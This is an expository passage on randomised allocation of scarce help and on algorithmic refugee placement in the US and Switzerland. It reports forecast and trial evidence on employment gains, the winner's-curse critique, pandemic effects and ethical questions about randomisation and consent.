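Drawing lots still leaves some people worse off. Suppose an agency has 100 places a year and its current rule prevents 20 bad outcomes per hundred places, while a lottery among all eligible people would prevent 10. Allocating ten places by lottery then leads to one additional bad outcome a year. If the resulting data improve the choice for the other 90 places enough to prevent 22 bad outcomes per hundred instead of 20, the agency prevents 1.8 more a year there, for a net gain of 0.8. However, the person who loses a place in the first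 year is usually not the one who benefits later.

Whether randomising is defensible therefore depends largely on how certain the need is and how directly the help meets it. Allocating beds at random on a freezing night would be wrong, because everyone knows that a bed protects someone from the cold. Randomising between rehousing and transitional housing is much easier to defend, since it was not clear from the St. Louis data which works better. Randomised queues are a reasonable compromise if the odds strongly favour people in greatest need, though some of them will still wait longer because of the draw.

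### Placing refugees with old records

Refugee placement shows that an agency can make useful forecasts from past assignments that were nearly random, even if nobody planned them as an experiment. Placement officers at American resettlement agencies didn't interview refugees before deciding where they would live, and mostly sent those without family ties wherever a local office had room. Switzerland assigned asylum seekers randomly to its 26 cantons in proportion to population. Officers in both countries therefore had little opportunity to act on information missing from the records.

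Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues (2018), in *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment*, used these records to predict each refugee's chance of finding a job in each place. They fitted a separate model for every location, so that a characteristic could matter more in one place than in another. Speaking French, for example, helps much more in a French-speaking canton. Because families move together, the researchers calculated the chance that at least one member would find work. For two adults with independent chances of 30% and 20%, this is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%. They then solved the assignment problem, keeping the number of cases sent to each place unchanged.

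They replayed the placement of recent arrivals whom they had not used to fit the models:

| | Refugees in the test | Employed under actual placement | Predicted under the best placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, after 90 days | 919 | 34% | 48% |
| Switzerland, in the third year | 888 | 15% | 26% |

These are large gains for a change that requires no additional places. But the forecasts in the last column came from the same models used to choose the placements, so they may be too high because of the winner's curse. Bastani and colleagues tested how large this error could be by simulating refugees and 43 American locations. They set each refugee's chance of a job to the average of one number for the refugee and one for the location, so that no rearrangement could raise total expected employment. The 2018 method still produced forecast gains of around 60%. The simulation shows that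 the method could have produced the gains forecast for real refugees even if there were none, though it doesn't prove that those gains were false.

In response, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, valued the American placements again with methods that use actual outcomes. Their main estimates of the gain, in percentage points with 95% intervals, include these:

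| Method | Original 2018 models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| The models' own forecasts | 13.2 | 8.4 |
| Doubly robust | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |

They also tried other versions, such as pooling the smallest locations, and most of the gains were statistically significant. They conclude that the winner's curse did not produce the original results, and suggest that their models avoided it by shrinking predictions towards the average. The estimates favour a real gain, but the intervals are wide enough to include a gain half as large as the models forecast.

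### The Swiss trial

The 2018 paper had called for a randomised trial, and the Swiss migration authority ran one between January 2020 and June 2023. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 2,000 cases (individuals or families). Placement officers saw a recommended canton for each case. For a random half of the cases, the algorithm had chosen the canton to maximise predicted employment, and for the rest it was drawn at random. Officers didn't know which kind of recommendation they were seeing, and followed it about 97% of the time.

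Each half had an identical set of places, so any gain from the algorithm had to come from better matches between people and cantons, rather than from sending more people to cantons with better labour markets. Only about 2.5% of adults in each half were missing from the records after three years.

Refugees assigned to a canton at random worked in 22.3% of the months in their first three years. Assignment by the algorithm raised this by 2.2 percentage points (95% interval from just above zero to 4.3). At the end of the three years, 44.8% of adults in the random half had a job, and the algorithm raised this by 4.6 points (0.8 to 8.5). The 2018 replay had predicted a gain of 11 points on a similar measure, so the gain in the trial was a little under half the predicted one.

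The trial tested a more restricted rule than the replay did, which could explain the shortfall without the winner's curse. The authority required each canton to receive a fixed share of each large nationality group, which ruled out many of the matches used in the replay. The algorithm also had to place people as they arrived, without knowing who would come next. And the register lacked education, occupation and earlier work experience, so the models had to rely on characteristics such as age, sex, nationality and native language. For people placed in 2022 and 2023, Bansak and colleagues calculated that the rule actually in use would produce a gain of 3.0 points of months worked. The real gain was 3.9 points.

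The pandemic probably reduced the gain as well. The early models were trained on data from a labour market that had since changed, and restaurants and hotels, which employ many refugees, had closed. People placed in 2020 and 2021 did no better in the cantons the model ranked highest than in those it ranked slightly lower, and the estimated gain was close to zero. Because the models predicted employment over three years, they couldn't be retrained on outcomes from the pandemic until long after it began. A model that predicted employment after six months could have been updated sooner, but it might have favoured cantons where people find work quickly and then lose it.

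This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the overall gain. The researchers had not planned to compare the periods, and estimating this kind of difference between groups requires a large sample. Chance alone would produce a difference that large 4% or 7% of the time, depending on the method. The true difference may well be smaller than the estimate.

Even with separate places, refugees from the two halves could also compete for jobs, because they lived in the same cantons. This effect was probably small, since the 2,000 cases were spread over the country and more than three years, but it could be larger if a government matched all its refugees this way.

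The objection to randomising is weak here, because Switzerland already placed these refugees at random and the trial gave half of them a placement expected to be better. However, the refugees did not know they were in a trial. A university ethics board waived consent because the trial was part of routine placement. Officials don't ask most refugees where they want to live under the ordinary procedure either, although their preferences might help predict where they would do well.

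Even the modest gain seems well worth its cost. Bansak and colleagues assume running costs of 50 Swiss francs per adult and estimate that the government saves about 1,300 francs net over three years, excluding development costs. Randomised tests of other complete systems are rare, but their results can also be encouraging. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year trial at Georgia State University in which advisers guided by data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. Trials like these can show that a whole system works better than the old one, but much larger trials would be needed to show which people it works better for.
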